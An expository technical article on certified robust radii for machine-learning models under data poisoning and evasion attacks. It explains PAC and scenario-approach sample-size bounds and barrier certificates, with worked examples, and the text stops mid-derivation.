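# Model-agnostic PAC guarantees for a certified robust radius

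## What a certified robust radius is

A certified robust radius is a size of data tampering up to which a method guarantees that a machine-learning model keeps working. The tampering may affect the model's training examples or the inputs it receives after training. The method may guarantee that one particular prediction stays the same, or that accuracy over a whole set of test examples stays high. The guarantee may cover every attack up to the stated size, or only most of the attacks that a random procedure would produce. Papers report all of these as a single number, so two radii of 0.1 can mean different things.

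### Training, accuracy and norms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which one can stack into a vector $\theta$. Training begins at a random $\theta$ and changes it step by step. At each step an algorithm takes a batch of labelled examples, works out how the model's errors on them depend on each parameter, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the errors shrink. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

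$$\theta(t+1) = f(\theta(t), D(t)),$$

where $D(t)$ is the batch at step $t$ and $f$ is the update rule. The largest networks in their experiments have about 11 million parameters. Data enter at every step, so whoever alters the data can push $\theta$ onto a different path and towards a different end point. What counts at the end is test accuracy, the share of examples in a held-out labelled set that the trained model classifies correctly.

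A norm measures the size of a perturbation, which is a change to the features of a data point, such as the pixel values of an image. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. One attacker brightens all four pixels by 0.1, and another brightens a single pixel by 0.2. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so it is 0.1 for the even change and 0.2 for the single-pixel change. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is 0.2 for both. A limit of 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ permits the even change but not the single-pixel one, while a limit of 0.2 in $\ell_2$ permits both. The two norms can differ more in larger images. Brightening all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.8.

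Taheri and colleagues measure an attack on a whole dataset by the largest norm of the change to any one point. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change each affected image by up to 0.1, however many images are affected. They separately track the share of data points that the attacker changes, called the corrupted fraction $\rho$.

### Poisoning and evasion

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning attacks happen during training, while evasion attacks modify the inputs of a trained model. NIST's definition of poisoning includes inserting new examples, changing labels, and tampering with the parameters or code. Taheri and colleagues certify against a narrower kind of poisoning, in which the attacker changes the features of existing training examples but not their labels. Their certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who adds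 mislabelled photographs to the training set, whatever the radius.

### One prediction or a whole test set

The older notion of a robust radius concerns one input to a fixed, trained model. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest $x'$ that the model puts in a different class, or zero if the model gets $x$ wrong. For a linear classifier, *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) gives the radius as $R = |w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert_2$. With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -2$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the numerator and denominator are both 5, so the radius is 1. The nearest point on the boundary is $(0.4, 0.2)$, and no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below 1 can change the class. A guarantee like this for a single input is a pointwise certificate.

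Taheri and colleagues define a robust radius for the whole training process. They measure degradation, the difference between a model's test accuracy when it is trained and tested on clean data and its accuracy after tampering. The user picks a degradation threshold $\alpha$, the largest loss of accuracy that is still tolerable. The robust radius is then the largest $\delta$ such that no poisoning of size up to $\delta$ causes degradation greater than $\alpha$. If no clean data exist to set a baseline, the user can specify a required accuracy instead. The same definition applies to evasion, with the perturbations made to the test set.

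The two notions are easiest to compare under evasion. Suppose a fixed model classifies ten test images correctly, with pointwise radii of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.30, and the attacker may perturb all ten. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the attacker must flip three images to break the threshold, which requires perturbations of at least 0.08. The radius for the test set is therefore 0.08, four times the smallest pointwise radius and about a quarter of the largest. At $\alpha = 0$, it drops to 0.02.

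Under poisoning, pointwise radii still give a lower bound for the test set by the same counting, but the true value may be higher because a single poisoned dataset has to flip all three images at once. A radius for the test set implies nothing about the pointwise radii. Suppose a clean model misclassifies images 1 to 5 out of 100, and a poisoned one misclassifies images 6 to 10 instead. Both models have 95% accuracy, so the degradation is zero, yet ten predictions have changed.

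Taheri and colleagues rightly count pointwise certification among the limitations of earlier work, since it doesn't establish how the model behaves overall. But certification over a whole test set can miss attacks on individual inputs. NIST's taxonomy includes targeted poisoning, which aims at a handful of chosen inputs. On a test set of 10,000 images, an attacker who causes one additional error lowers accuracy by 0.0001, which is within any practical threshold.

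### Robust, certified and empirical radius

The robust radius is a fact about the model or the training process, and usually nobody knows it. What people have are numbers on either side of it. A certified radius is one that a method guarantees, and if the guarantee is worst-case (it covers every permitted perturbation) the certified radius cannot exceed the robust radius. An empirical radius is the largest perturbation size at which the attacks actually tried caused no failure. A cleverer attack might have succeeded with less, so the empirical radius lies above the robust one, give or take the spacing of the sizes tried:

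$$\text{worst-case certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{empirical}.$$

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured all three in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. They computed a certified radius with a fast method that bounds each neuron's response between two straight lines, and ran an exact solver called Reluplex where feasible. They also recorded the smallest perturbation with which a strong attack succeeded, which is the upper limit of the empirical radius.

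| MNIST network | Certified | Exact | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0308 | infeasible | 0.1291 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0222 | infeasible | 0.1484 |

The values are $\ell_\infty$ radii averaged over 100 images. For the small networks, the radius found by the attack is close to the exact radius, which is two and a half to three times the certified radius. For the large networks, the attack's radius is four to seven times the certified radius, and the exact radius could be anywhere between them.

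Attacks were the better guide for these toy networks, but a failed attack does not show that no better attack exists. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes this point about a well-known defence that resisted projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the model's gradients to a damaging perturbation. The claim that the defence was secure rested on the observation that PGD was nearly the best attack of its kind, which is not a formal guarantee. Zhai and colleagues note that more carefully designed attacks later broke most of the defences claimed to be effective in those years.

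Certificates can also fail because their proofs assume real numbers, while computers round. Jin and colleagues searched just inside computed radii for perturbations that flip the class. When they also measured the perturbations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they found such perturbations for more than half of their random linear classifiers, where the exact formula above applies, and in up to 15% of the cases for an MNIST neural network. To fix this, they propose interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the rounding.

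The certified radii in Taheri and colleagues may exceed the true robust radius, because their guarantee is probabilistic. For one MNIST network under PGD poisoning, they report an empirical radius of 0.14 and a certified radius of 0.13 in $\ell_\infty$, at a certified accuracy of 90%. For a larger network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the radii are 1.21 and 0.92 in $\ell_2$, at 75%. They describe the empirical radius as an optimistic upper bound and reduce it until their checks pass, so the certified radius cannot exceed the empirical one. A worst-case certified radius is known to lie below the true radius, so a small gap between it and the empirical radius is a sign that the certificate is tight. Taheri and colleagues read their own small gap this way, but their certified radius of 0.13 could be above or below the true one.

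### Why nobody computes the exact radius

Most of the hardness results concern networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as every neuron's input keeps the same sign, the network is linear and the simple formula applies. But a perturbation can switch neurons on and off, and 40 neurons allow about a trillion on-off patterns. The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex proved that verifying robustness for such networks is NP-complete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts. An efficient algorithm for this problem would also provide efficient algorithms for a long list of famous problems that have no known ones.

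Complete verifiers always reach the right answer but need exponential time in the worst case. Weng and colleagues could use Reluplex, a complete verifier, on MNIST only for networks with fewer than 100 neurons. Incomplete verifiers solve a simplified problem quickly but sometimes fail to certify a radius that is safe.

Even approximating the radius can be hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true $\ell_1$ radius, where $n$ is the number of neurons and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to the input. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a standard conjecture about exponential running times, plain enumeration is close to the best possible method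 for basic verification questions. The exponent in enumeration's running time grows with the number of input dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784.

These are worst-case results, but the hardness does not seem limited to networks with finely tuned weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a proof by Soltanalian that, under a similar complexity assumption, exact verification stays hard even after small random noise has shifted every parameter.

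Everything so far concerns a network that has already been trained. With poisoning, the analysis must also cover training itself. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so the attacker can alter about 47 million pixel values, and finding the effect of any one set of changes requires training a model on the altered data. Taheri and colleagues note that the update rule under an unknown attack has no usable formula and that there are infinitely many conditions to check. They call the exact problem intractable and do not try to solve it.

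### The question of December 2025

In a preprint posted on 24 December 2025, Taheri and colleagues argue that one can certify, for any machine-learning model, a poisoning budget in an $\ell_p$ norm within which the loss of accuracy stays below $\alpha$, without knowing the architecture, the attack strategy or the fraction of data corrupted. They argue that existing certificates fix the attacker's budget in advance, depend on a particular architecture, or protect only single predictions, and that some also require knowing how many points the attacker has corrupted. Their method trains a model many times on perturbed data and fits a barrier certificate, a tool from control theory, to the resulting parameter vectors. In a successor paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri and Zamani (2026) include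 the randomness of training in their model of the process and state that accuracy stays above the threshold "with a certified probability".

Both papers rely on a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. Such a guarantee uses a random sample of cases to bound the violation probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that a new case from the same distribution breaks the certified condition. The bound holds with confidence $1-\beta$ rather than certainty, because the sample may be unrepresentative. For the MNIST network with the radius of 0.13, 1,800 sampled scenarios give an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 with 99.99% confidence.

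The difficulty lies in what is drawn at random as a "case". *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) samples inputs at random, then uses a separate procedure to search for harmful perturbations around each one. In the proof by Taheri and colleagues, the probability distribution is over pairs of a parameter vector and a perturbation of the data, so the perturbations are also sampled. Their theorem covers all perturbations up to the certified radius, with a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$, but the proof establishes the condition for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the scenarios drawn from that distribution. If one perturbed dataset in a million ruins the model, the bound of 0.005 still holds, even though an attacker may be able to find that dataset by searching for it.

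## The two error terms and the number of samples

A PAC guarantee has two error terms, the violation probability $\varepsilon$ and the limit $\beta$ on the chance of a misleading sample. Taheri and colleagues use a formula that relates both to the number of scenarios $N$ for every certificate they report.

### A run of clean trials

Suppose a tester has settled on a condition that each scenario either meets or breaks. For Taheri and colleagues, a scenario consists of an initialisation, a perturbed dataset and the resulting training run. Let $v$ be the true probability that a scenario breaks the condition, which nobody knows. One scenario meets the condition with probability $1-v$, and $N$ independent scenarios all meet it with probability $(1-v)^N$. If $v$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, this is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The tester wants it to be at most $\beta$:

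$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The inequality reverses because both logarithms are negative. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$ the quotient is 916.4, so the tester needs 917 scenarios. If all 917 meet the condition, the tester claims that $v$ is at most 0.01. The claim could be false, but if $v$ is above 0.01, the probability that all 917 scenarios meet the condition is below 0.0001.

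| $\varepsilon$ | $N$ for $\beta = 10^{-2}$ | $N$ for $\beta = 10^{-4}$ | $N$ for $\beta = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 180 | 360 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 917 | 1,833 |
| 0.005 | 919 | 1,838 | 3,675 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 9,206 | 18,412 |

Each step to the right squares $\beta$ and doubles $N$, because $\ln \beta^2 = 2 \ln \beta$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten multiplies $N$ by about ten, because $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\beta = 0.0001$, a rule of thumb is $N \approx 9.2/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\beta$ therefore takes fewer extra samples than reducing $\varepsilon$ by the same factor. With roughly 1,835 scenarios, a tester can either keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and reduce the chance of a misleading sample to one in a hundred million, or keep $\beta$ at 0.0001 and halve $\varepsilon$ to 0.005.

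When each scenario requires a full training run, it is more natural to choose the number of scenarios $N$ first and compute $\varepsilon$ from it. Taheri and colleagues do this with $\beta$ fixed at 0.0001, using $\varepsilon = 1 - \beta^{1/N}$. Their 1,800 scenarios for the MNIST network with the radius of 0.13 give 0.0051, which they report as 0.005. For another MNIST network, 2,500 scenarios give 0.0037, but their table has 0.003, which would take 3,066 scenarios. These differences come from rounding, and most of them make the certificate look slightly stronger than it is. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, got only 200 scenarios, so its $\varepsilon$ is 0.045. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 46 times as many runs.

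### What each probability ranges over

The violation probability refers to a single new draw from the scenario distribution $\mathbb{P}$. The confidence refers to the draw of the entire sample. Writing $\mathbb{P}^N$ for the probability over $N$ independent draws, the guarantee for a fixed condition is that, if $v > \varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{P}^N\{\text{all } N \text{ scenarios meet the condition}\} \le \beta.$$

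The model's probability of failure in a new scenario is bounded by $\varepsilon$, not $\beta$, with confidence $1-\beta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, the guarantee therefore allows a model that fails in one new scenario out of a hundred. If the model's failure probability is $v$, the probability that it passes the test and then fails in the very next scenario is $v(1-v)^N$. This is largest at $v = 1/(N+1)$, and for $N = 917$ it never exceeds about 0.0004. However, that figure is the joint probability of passing the test and then failing. Once a model has been certified, the bound on its failure probability in the next scenario is still 0.01, with the same confidence $1-\beta$.

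The share of certificates that are true depends on which models people submit for testing as well as on $\beta$, so it can differ from $1-\beta$. Suppose a laboratory tests 100,000 models, each with a violation probability of 0.011, against the claim that $v$ is at most 0.01. Each model passes all 917 trials with probability $0.989^{917}$, or about 0.00004, so the laboratory can expect to issue four certificates, all of them false. The guarantee still holds, because each bad model had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing.

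*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studies systems, such as vehicles, that are pushed around by random disturbances known only from samples. It explicitly states its guarantee as an implication: with confidence at least $1-\beta$ over the sampled disturbances, if the procedure accepts, the system stays safe over the stated number of steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A procedure that rejects everything would satisfy this, because a PAC guarantee limits false acceptances but doesn't specify how often a good model is accepted.

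The violation probability equals the share of permitted perturbations that cause failure if the tester samples them uniformly, but other sampling methods can make it larger or smaller. Suppose perturbation sizes run from 0 to 0.1 and the model fails at every size above 0.09, which is a tenth of the range. If the tester draws sizes uniformly, the violation probability is 0.1. If the tester draws two sizes each time and keeps the smaller, it is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and if the tester keeps the larger, it is 0.19. The harmful region is the same in all three cases. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its own sampled guarantee, where $\varepsilon$ limits the relative volume of the bad region if the sampling distribution is uniform. An attack algorithm such as PGD does not uniformly search a ball of image perturbations, which has hundreds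 of dimensions, so the violation probability under PGD need not equal the harmful share of the ball.

The bound also covers only how often scenarios fail, not how badly. If the condition is that accuracy falls by at most $\alpha$, a scenario that lowers accuracy by slightly more than $\alpha$ and one that ruins the model each count as one violation.

This two-part form of guarantee comes from learning theory. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning a rule from random labelled examples. The rule should be approximately correct, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on new examples from the same distribution, and the learner should probably find such a rule, with a probability of at least $1-\beta$ over the random examples. A learner's task is harder than that of the tester above, because the learner picks its rule after looking at the data. If it can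 pick from $M$ rules, the chance that at least one rule with error greater than $\varepsilon$ fits all $N$ examples is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With 1,000 candidate rules, the number of examples needed rises from 917 to 1,604.

### Allowing some failures

The formula requires that no trial fail, which good models often don't achieve. A model with a true violation probability of 0.002, one fifth of the 0.01 limit, has only a 16% chance of completing 917 trials without a failure.

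A tester can instead allow up to $k$ failures. If $v > \varepsilon$, the chance of seeing at most $k$ failures in $N$ independent trials is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

where the binomial coefficient $\binom{N}{i}$ counts the ways of choosing which $i$ trials fail. The tester again picks $N$ so that this is at most $\beta$. For $k = 0$ the sum has a single term, $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, and the simple formula returns. The table gives the cost for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, along with the chance that the good model passes.

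| Failures allowed | Scenarios needed | Chance that a model with $v = 0.002$ passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 917 | 16% |
| 1 | 1,171 | 32% |
| 2 | 1,387 | 48% |
| 9 | 2,611 | 96% |

Increasing the number of scenarios by a factor of less than three raises the chance of recognising a good model from about one in six to almost certainty, with the same protection against bad ones. A tester who has already run 917 scenarios and seen one failure can use the sum to find that this result supports an $\varepsilon$ of just under 0.013. However, the tester cannot keep adding scenarios until the count looks good, because each extra look at the data is another chance to get a good count by luck.

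Taheri and colleagues use the version that allows no failures. When a sampled scenario breaks their conditions, their algorithm lowers the radius and tries again, so a low but nonzero failure rate at a given radius tends to reduce the model's certified radius.

### The robust, chance-constrained and scenario programs

So far the tester has only checked a condition. Often one also wants to choose something, such as the settings of a controller, so that a condition holds across all scenarios. This leads to optimisation under uncertain constraints. Let $z$ be a list of $R$ numbers to choose, the decision variables, and let $c \cdot z$ be a cost to minimise. Let $g(z, s) \le 0$ mean that the choice $z$ is acceptable in scenario $s$. Three problems then share the same cost and differ in their constraints:

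$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{robust program:} \quad & g(z,s) \le 0 \ \text{ for every scenario } s,\\
\text{chance-constrained program:} \quad & \mathbb{P}\{s : g(z,s) > 0\} \le \varepsilon,\\
\text{scenario program:} \quad & g(z,s_i) \le 0 \ \text{ for the sampled } s_1, \dots, s_N.
\end{aligned}
$$

A solution of the robust program has a worst-case guarantee. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) contrasts this deterministic approach with chance-constrained optimisation, which leaves out a set of scenarios with a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ and dates back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. Both programs are usually hard to solve, because the robust one typically has infinitely many constraints and the chance-constrained one requires probabilities that nobody can compute exactly.

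The scenario program has only $N$ constraints, so a standard solver can handle it as long as the problem is convex in $z$. Convexity means that any mixture of two acceptable choices is also acceptable, so the acceptable choices cannot form separate regions. The constraints can vary with the scenario $s$ in any way. As Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) explain in an introduction to the method, the designer must accept robustness against a large majority of situations rather than all of them, but can decide how large that majority is.

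Taheri and colleagues use a single decision variable, the margin $\eta$, in all three programs. By this stage they have a barrier certificate, a function of the model's parameters that must have the correct sign in each region. With the signs arranged so that negative values satisfy the conditions, $\eta$ must be at least as large as every value of the function, and the program minimizes $\eta$. In the robust program, this constraint covers all parameter vectors and all permitted perturbations, and a negative solution would be an exact certificate. In the scenario program, $\eta$ is the largest of the $N$ sampled values, and it must be at most zero.

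If the values vary continuously, there is a level $t$ that a new value exceeds with probability exactly $\varepsilon$. New values exceed the sampled maximum with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ only if all $N$ sampled values fall below $t$, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The formula for clean trials therefore still holds when the tester reads one number off the sample, provided that number is the maximum. The bound does not depend on the margin. Among the certificates that Taheri and colleagues highlight, the margin ranges from $-0.01$ to $-0.11$, but the values of $\varepsilon$ follow from $N$ alone.

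### More than one decision variable

With more decision variables, the solution can adapt more closely to the sample, and so it may fit the sampled scenarios better than it fits new ones. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, worked out how much this costs. Let $z_N^*$ be the solution of a convex scenario program with $R$ decision variables, and let $V(z_N^*)$ be its violation probability. Then

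$$\mathbb{P}^N\{V(z_N^*) > \varepsilon\} \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{R-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

Here $V(z_N^*)$ is random because the solution $z_N^*$ depends on the sample. The theorem assumes that a solution exists and is unique, although Campi and Garatti show how to break ties.

The proof relies on support constraints, which are the sampled constraints whose removal would change the solution. A convex program with $R$ decision variables has at most $R$ of them. In one of the authors' examples, the program finds the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. The strip has three decision variables (slope, height and half its width), and three points touching its edges determine it, so removing any other point does not change it. The theorem gives a confidence of about $1 - 10^{-5}$ that the strip contains at least 99% of the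 distribution from which the points came.

When a problem has exactly $R$ support constraints, one can follow the calculation through. There are $\binom{N}{R}$ ways to choose which $R$ scenarios support the solution, and by symmetry all are equally likely. Take one such group, and let $u$ be the violation probability of the solution that the group produces on its own. This group supports the overall solution only if the remaining $N-R$ scenarios all satisfy it, which happens with probability $(1-u)^{N-R}$. Some group has to be the supporting one, so these probabilities, averaged over $u$ and added up over all groups, must come to 1 for every $N$. Campi and Garatti prove that only one distribution of $u$ achieves this, namely the one in which $u$ is at most $a$ with probability $a^R$. Adding up the cases with $u > \varepsilon$ then gives

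$$\binom{N}{R} \int_\varepsilon^1 (1-u)^{N-R}\, R\, u^{R-1}\, du = \sum_{i=0}^{R-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The bound is exact for problems with as many support constraints as decision variables. With fewer support constraints, it still holds but is conservative. For example, finding the smallest disc around a set of points involves three decision variables, but sometimes only two of the points determine the disc.

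For $R = 1$ the sum reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, increasing the number of decision variables from $R = 1$ to $R = 10$ raises the required number of scenarios from 917 to 2,611, which is less than three times as many. The test above that allows nine failures has the same requirement because the two sums are identical.

Taheri and colleagues credit their formula to Calafiore and Campi (2006), *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*. That paper gave an explicit bound on the number of samples, but the bound that Campi and Garatti attribute to earlier work, $\binom{N}{R}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-R}$, is weaker. Its derivation uses only the fact that $u$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and ignores how $u$ is distributed. For the strip, it bounds the probability of a bad outcome by 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With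 ten decision variables, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, it requires 8,675 scenarios, compared with 2,942 under the 2008 theorem. For $R = 1$, it requires 1,655 instead of 917. The formula in Taheri and colleagues is correct, but its justification is the 2008 theorem or the direct argument about the maximum.

### Why the size of the model does not appear

These bounds don't depend on the number of pixels in an image or parameters in a network. Each trial records only whether the condition held, so the arithmetic is the same as for repeated coin tosses. In the experiments by Taheri and colleagues, 1,000 scenarios give an $\varepsilon$ of 0.009 for SVHN networks with 1.5 million and 11 million parameters.

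Network size matters indirectly because it affects how much computation each run takes. Taheri and colleagues used 1,500 to 2,500 scenarios for their MNIST networks but only 200 to 600 for CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the computation required in the harder settings. As a result, the violation probability is up to 0.045 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.006 or less on MNIST.

The number of decision variables, $R$, does enter the bound, and it stays at 1 only because nothing else is fitted to the $N$ scenarios. The model's parameters are part of what each scenario produces, so they are not decision variables. The barrier certificate is a neural network that takes the full parameter vector as input, so for a model with 11 million parameters, its first layer alone has at least 11 million weights. The theorem would not cover fitting those weights to the same scenarios, because training a neural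 network is not a convex problem. Even if it did, the weights would count toward $R$, and $N$ would have to exceed roughly $R/\varepsilon$, which is over a billion scenarios for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Taheri and colleagues therefore train the barrier on one set of runs and draw new runs for the scenario program.

Kong and colleagues take a middle course. Their neural certificates show that a randomly disturbed system will probably reach a goal before it enters an unsafe region. They train the whole certificate by ordinary means, freeze everything except the last layer, and then fit the last layer's weights with a scenario program, which is convex. Their bound is

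$$N \ge \frac{2\,(\ln(1/\beta) + d)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights in the last layer. The dimension of the system is absent. With 100,000 samples and $\beta = 10^{-9}$, they report an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0013 for a system with two dimensions, 0.00056 for one with five and 0.0013 for one with ten. With a million samples, all three values fall by a factor of ten. The extra decision variables were necessary, because with the last layer frozen as well, at least one sample broke a constraint in every case they tried.

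In the same paper, Kong and colleagues also obtain a guarantee over the whole space, with no exceptions, by dividing the space into cells and bounding the certificate on each one. In five dimensions this took 342,208 cells and nearly 32 hours, compared with about three seconds for the scenario program with 100,000 samples. They did not try this method in ten dimensions. The sampled bound does not depend on dimension because it allows a small set of scenarios to fail without identifying which ones. Methods that fill the gaps between samples, such as those based on ε-nets, bring back the dependence on dimension.

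### What the formula assumes

The derivation multiplies probabilities, so the scenarios must be independent. Suppose 920 training runs consist of 92 perturbed datasets with ten initialisations each. If the dataset alone determines whether a run fails, there are only 92 independent trials, and the bound on the violation probability at $\beta = 0.0001$ is 0.095 instead of the 0.01 that 920 independent runs would give. One initialisation per dataset would give the same bound with a tenth of the computation.

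All scenarios, including the future ones the guarantee covers, must also come from one fixed distribution. The distribution can be unknown as long as it can be sampled, hence the claim that a certificate needs no formula for the model or the attack. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, assume that the behaviour they sample during training is representative of behaviour in deployment, and they call this assumption trivial. It is not trivial, and their own introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety. Campi and Garatti are more careful, writing that the distribution sometimes gives the actual probabilities of events and sometimes only the relative importance of different cases. A poisoning attacker does not draw perturbations at random, so a change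 of distribution is normal under poisoning attacks.

Finally, the tester must choose the condition before seeing the sample, apart from the $R$ decision variables that the theorem accounts for. Wu and colleagues warn that a bound for one fixed choice does not automatically hold for a choice that depends on the data, and they suspect that several earlier papers on barrier certificates omit the extra argument this requires. Reusing the same scenarios while searching for a radius would make the choice depend on the data. One of their remedies extends the counting argument for $M$ rules to infinite families by using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For barrier functions that are linear in $m$ adjustable coefficients, the VC dimension is at most $m$, so the number of fitted quantities again determines how many samples the tester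 needs.

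## How a training run is turned into a certificate

The sample-size formula works for any condition a tester fixes in advance. The simplest would be that each poisoned training run ends with a degradation of at most $\alpha$. Taheri and colleagues instead check three conditions on a barrier certificate, a function that separates the parameter vectors training can reach from those with unacceptable accuracy. If these conditions held everywhere, they would prove the radius for every permitted perturbation, but Taheri and colleagues can check them only on sampled runs.

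Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed barrier certificates in 2004 for systems that evolve in continuous time. Engineers can often compute a barrier directly when polynomial equations describe the system. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) does this with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Neural network training does not have such convenient equations.

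### Training as a dynamical system

The update rule $\theta(t+1) = f(\theta(t), D(t))$ makes training a dynamical system, with the parameter vector $\theta$ as its state and the possibly poisoned batch $D(t)$ as its input. Training starts at a vector in the initial set $\Theta_0$ and follows a path through parameter space. The threshold $\alpha$ divides this space into a safe set $\Theta_s$, where degradation is at most $\alpha$, and an unsafe set $\Theta_u$, where it exceeds $\alpha$.

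Taheri and colleagues claim that their guarantee is model-agnostic because the barrier takes only $\theta$ as its input, even though the architecture, the optimiser and the attack all influence the path.

The description assumes that $\theta(t)$ and the batch together determine $\theta(t+1)$, which is true of plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that Taheri and colleagues use in many experiments, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so two runs with the same parameters and the same batch can produce different values of $\theta(t+1)$. Adding these averages to the state would fix this, but would make the state about three times as long.

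### Three conditions and an induction

A barrier certificate for the radius $\delta$ is a function $B$ that assigns a number to each parameter vector and satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
(1)\quad & B(\theta) \le 0 && \text{for every initial } \theta \in \Theta_0,\\
(2)\quad & B(\theta) > 0 && \text{for every unsafe } \theta \in \Theta_u,\\
(3)\quad & B(f(\theta, D)) \le 0 && \text{whenever } B(\theta) \le 0.
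\end{aligned}
$$

Condition (3) must hold for all data $D$ that the attacker can produce with perturbations of size up to $\delta$.

Induction over training steps proves that the final model is safe. At step 0, condition (1) gives $B(\theta(0)) \le 0$. If $B(\theta(t)) \le 0$ at some step $t$, condition (3) gives $B(\theta(t+1)) \le 0$, whatever the attacker did to the data. The value is therefore non-positive at every step, including the last. Condition (2) makes the value positive for any unsafe vector, so the final vector is in $\Theta_s$ and the degradation is at most $\alpha$.

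In Prajna and Jadbabaie's version, the barrier's value must never rise as the system evolves. Condition (3) is weaker because the value may rise as long as it does not cross zero.

Condition (3) treats each step separately, so it also covers an attacker who picks a new perturbation at every step. But most poisoners have to choose their changes before training begins. An exact barrier therefore protects against a stronger attacker than necessary, and the radius it certifies may be smaller than the true one.

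In evasion attacks, the perturbations don't affect the training path because training uses clean data. They change the measured accuracy of the final model and so determine which end points count as unsafe. The rest of the argument is the same.

### A barrier that can be written down

A model with one parameter shows how the conditions produce a radius. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the correct class is "high" above 0.5 and "low" below it. The model classifies an input as high if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$, so its test accuracy is $1 - |\theta - 0.5|$. Each training step moves the threshold a tenth of the way towards the mean $m$ of the training inputs:

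$$\theta(t+1) = 0.9\,\theta(t) + 0.1\,m.$$

On clean data $m$ is 0.5, and the threshold approaches 0.5, where accuracy is perfect. An attacker who can shift every input by up to $\delta$ can put $m$ anywhere between $0.5-\delta$ and $0.5+\delta$. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, measured against perfect accuracy, so thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 are safe. Let the initial threshold be between 0.45 and 0.55.

The function $B(\theta) = |\theta - 0.5| - 0.1$ is a barrier. It is at most $-0.05$ on the initial thresholds and positive on the unsafe ones. For condition (3), take a threshold whose distance from 0.5 is at most 0.1. One step later, the distance is at most $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1\,\delta$, which is at most 0.1 when $\delta \le 0.1$. So the certified radius is 0.1, and it holds for every attack and any number of steps.

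If training stops after 20 steps, the true robust radius is slightly larger. In the worst case the threshold starts at 0.55 and the attacker holds $m$ at $0.5+\delta$, which gives a final distance of

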